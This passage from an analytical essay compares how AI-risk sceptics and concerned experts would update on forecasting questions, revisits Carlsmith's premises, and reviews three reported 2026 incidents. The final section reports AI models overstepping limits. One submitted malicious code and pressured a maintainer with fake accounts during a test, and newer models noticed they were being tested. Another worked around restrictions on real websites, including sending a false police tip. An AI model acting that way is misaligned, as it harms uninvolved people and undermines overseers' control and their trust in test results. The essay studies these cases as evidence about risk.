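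An alarming event can score low because it is unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening.

The table gives each group's median share of the maximum for the leading questions. Rosenberg and colleagues did not sort the questions by driver, so the last column shows only the closest match.

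| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Closest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | Alignment difficulty |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | Deployment pressure, if any |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | Alignment difficulty |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | Correctability |
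| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | None in particular |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | None in particular |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | Correctability |

The concerned group would learn most from news about alignment, while the sceptics looked for evidence of dangerous technology or dangerous behaviour. Each group's top question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These questions identify a source of evidence but not an assumption about AI. Alignment researchers might halve their risk estimates, for example, because alignment proved easy or because governments slowed development.

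The sceptics' order also depends on the measure. The question about replication and shutdown ranks eighth for them by median absolute value, the measure Rosenberg and colleagues used, but second by median share of the maximum. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, most of the sceptics' ranking proved to be noise, although the concerned group's first few questions kept their places fairly well.

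### Five per cent of the gap

The answer to the question about replication and shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides the most. The question refers to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, but findings from a similar group would also count. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

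The concerned forecaster in this pair would move from 22.9% to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities, and to 19.4% if they didn't. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. Finding the abilities would therefore widen the gap between the two to about 30 percentage points, while not finding them would narrow it to about 19.

Even the modest expected narrowing depends on whose probability of the finding one uses. Rosenberg and colleagues used 22%, a compromise between the concerned member's 31.5% and the sceptic's 15%. The expected gap would shrink by nearly two percentage points at 15%, but not at all at 31.5%, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect their own estimate to fall on average. The pair would converge mainly because the concerned member thinks the finding is more likely than the sceptic does.

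There is also some evidence that people are poor at predicting their own turning points. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six cited the serious reaction from governments and the public that spring. On the question about two growing disasters, after about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such events to raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a more detailed version, the median estimate was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

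### Disagreements beyond 2030

The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI and not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. They also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 in the concerned group.

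The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. For a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the concerned group put the total chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group gave 35% for the years before 2100, 3% for the next century and 1% for the rest of the period. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods.

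This supports the timing view more than Bates's survey could, because Bates's respondents had to assume that AGI exists. Rosenberg and colleagues also identified disagreements about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. They did not rank these reasons.

Of the 22 participants, ten thought that a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

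### Conditional trees

For the Institute's other study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person for plausible events that would substantially change their estimate, then asked what would matter next if those events did or didn't happen. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Because full ratings were expensive, eight sceptical superforecasters rated only 13 of these questions, along with popular ones from forecasting websites. Eleven concerned experts rated a smaller set, with four to six answering each question.

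This time, the outcome was the human population falling below 5,000 by 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The superforecasters' average estimate of its probability was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table shows the mean share of the maximum value of information, again with the closest driver added.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts | Closest driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked | Correctability |
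| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, among other restrictions | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% | Correctability |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% | Timing |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% | Correctability and alignment difficulty |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% | None in particular |
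| AI investment is high, but alignment remains very hard and gets too little political attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% | Alignment difficulty and deployment pressure |
| No AGI passes the tests for alignment | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% | Alignment difficulty |

As in the first study, the worried experts cared most about alignment, while the sceptics cared more about harm and whether people could stop it. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises differed from him most on disempowerment. Three exercises therefore point to a similar division. The three exercises aren't fully independent, because the Institute's two studies share researchers, a funder and a style of question.

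The rankings of individual questions are much weaker evidence. One superforecaster gave the restrictions on voting and money a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. For that person, the question had about 25% of the maximum value. Without that answer, the question's average value among superforecasters would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in either group after correcting for the number of comparisons.

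The same event can also move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by half on average, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they would take it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked about combinations of four events, which the 2023 exercise had not done. The events were the million deaths, the restrictions, the pathogens and the attempt to disable an AI. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average, by then 0.94%, would rise about 10.7-fold to about 10%, still below where the experts started.

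### What has happened to the 2030 questions

One question in the 2023 exercise was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030. It seems to have been answered early, because researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, in November 2026. The formal answer depends on a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, who have to judge whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

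The sceptics had given this a 20% chance, compared with 10% from the concerned group. The question ranked 15th of 37 by median value of information for the concerned group, and its median value for the sceptics was zero. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% with such a solution and about 24% without one, while the median sceptic would put it at 0.12% with one and 0.10% without. A huge advance in capability can therefore leave the disagreement about catastrophe almost unchanged.

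A second question is whether AI will be more accurate in 2030 than the median forecast of ten superforecasters. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. AI now looks very likely to be more accurate than the superforecasters in 2030, but the question had almost no bearing on the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe.

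The question about replication and shutdown may be hard to settle even with evidence. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding being deactivated" requires. An AI might only need to keep spare copies with several cloud providers, or it might need to break into secured computing clusters, which is far harder.

A survey in 2030 will measure whether superforecasters have changed their minds about extinction. There are early signs from seven of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study, who gave new estimates in early 2024. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, and five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether events or the exercise itself had caused the changes.

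Later figures come from other people, so they don't show whether the 22 participants of 2023 have changed their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) revisited forecasts that a separate panel first made in summer 2025. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

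Forecasters' track records help somewhat in deciding whom to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' doubts about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to discount their views on containment, which depend on how institutions behave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions about several kinds of risk from the Institute's 2022 tournament.

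The Institute now also publishes weekly risk forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks the models how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, which directly tests timing as a driver. But Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters have not yet shown they can do well.

### Settling two of Carlsmith's premises

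Events have also changed what Carlsmith's model has left to explain. Setting his timelines and incentives premises to certainty leaves:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

This raises his estimate from about 5% to about 10%, and all the remaining uncertainty is in the other four premises. If he also became certain of either the alignment difficulty premise or the disempowerment premise, his estimate would rise to about 25%.

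There is a strong case for treating the timelines premise as settled, because an APS system has to outperform the best humans at only some of the tasks that confer power. Scientific research is one of them, and AI has now helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Current models also plan and carry out long tasks. Strategic awareness is the part of the APS definition they are least certain to meet, because a model may know how to influence one person without accurately understanding what gaining and keeping power over people would make possible.

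Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives, that specialised tools might make agents unnecessary, looks much weaker now that the leading companies all sell general-purpose agents. However, demand for today's agents is evidence of demand for APS systems only if today's agents have, or will soon need, strategic awareness. If each of the two premises is given a probability of 95% instead of certainty, the product is 8.9%, and at 90% each it is 8.0%. The difference between these figures matters little compared with the doubt about the other four premises.

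The 10% uses only Carlsmith's 2021 opinions, with two questions removed, so treating it as a current estimate would be a mistake. His probabilities for the later premises were averages over worlds in which APS systems arrive at any time before 2070. If these systems have arrived by 2026, researchers have had less time to solve alignment than in most of those worlds, and more years remain in which something could go wrong. Both are reasons to raise those probabilities. Reassuring experience with the systems built so far would be a reason to lower them.

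Settling these two premises would not bring the superforecasters closer to Carlsmith either. They were already more confident than he was about both, so the product of their medians would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

### Three cases from 2026

Individual incidents can inform the remaining premises, but using one to update a premise's probability requires an estimate of how much more likely the incident is if the premise is true than if it is false. If an incident is twice as likely when alignment is hard as when it isn't, Carlsmith's 40% for that premise rises to 57%, and the 10% product to about 14%. If the incident is half as likely, the premise falls to 25% and the product to about 6%. Nobody has measured these ratios for the cases below.

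The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the first incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In later replays, telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often recognised the harm when asked about it separately.

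This case bears most directly on alignment difficulty, because it shows that a model can give the right answer about harmful conduct and still engage in it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use. The case is weaker evidence for Carlsmith's fourth premise, on power-seeking failures, because that premise requires a trillion dollars of damage from deployed systems. The Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and reported no resulting harm.

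The second case is whether developers release systems they know are flawed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

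Testing made an unsafe system unattractive to deploy, which counts against Carlsmith's third premise, on alignment difficulty. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the report. Either its researchers had fixed the problems quickly, which would suggest that alignment is manageable, or some problems remained that the tests could not detect. The decision to delay also shows that competitive pressure does not always lead a company to deploy an unsafe system, though a delay of weeks hurts a company much less than one of years.

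Together these cases come close to satisfying the Institute's question about developers disabling a costly AI after it seeks power, but they do not clearly do so. The question lists hacking and manipulating people as qualifying behaviour, but withholding a model from release is not the same as trying to disable or destroy it. The conditional-trees study has a similar question about deceptive AI, which requires a costly incident. A judge who read either question slightly differently could resolve it as a yes, an outcome that superforecasters had expected to raise their estimates.

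Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes the third case. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This is relevant to the disempowerment premise because it concerns whether people notice misbehaviour and can stop it. People did both, but not always quickly. One false tip to a police website in July took two months to come to light. A company can easily cut off internet access for its own test models when they do not resist, whereas Carlsmith's premise is about systems that have already done enormous damage and may be working to keep people from shutting them down.
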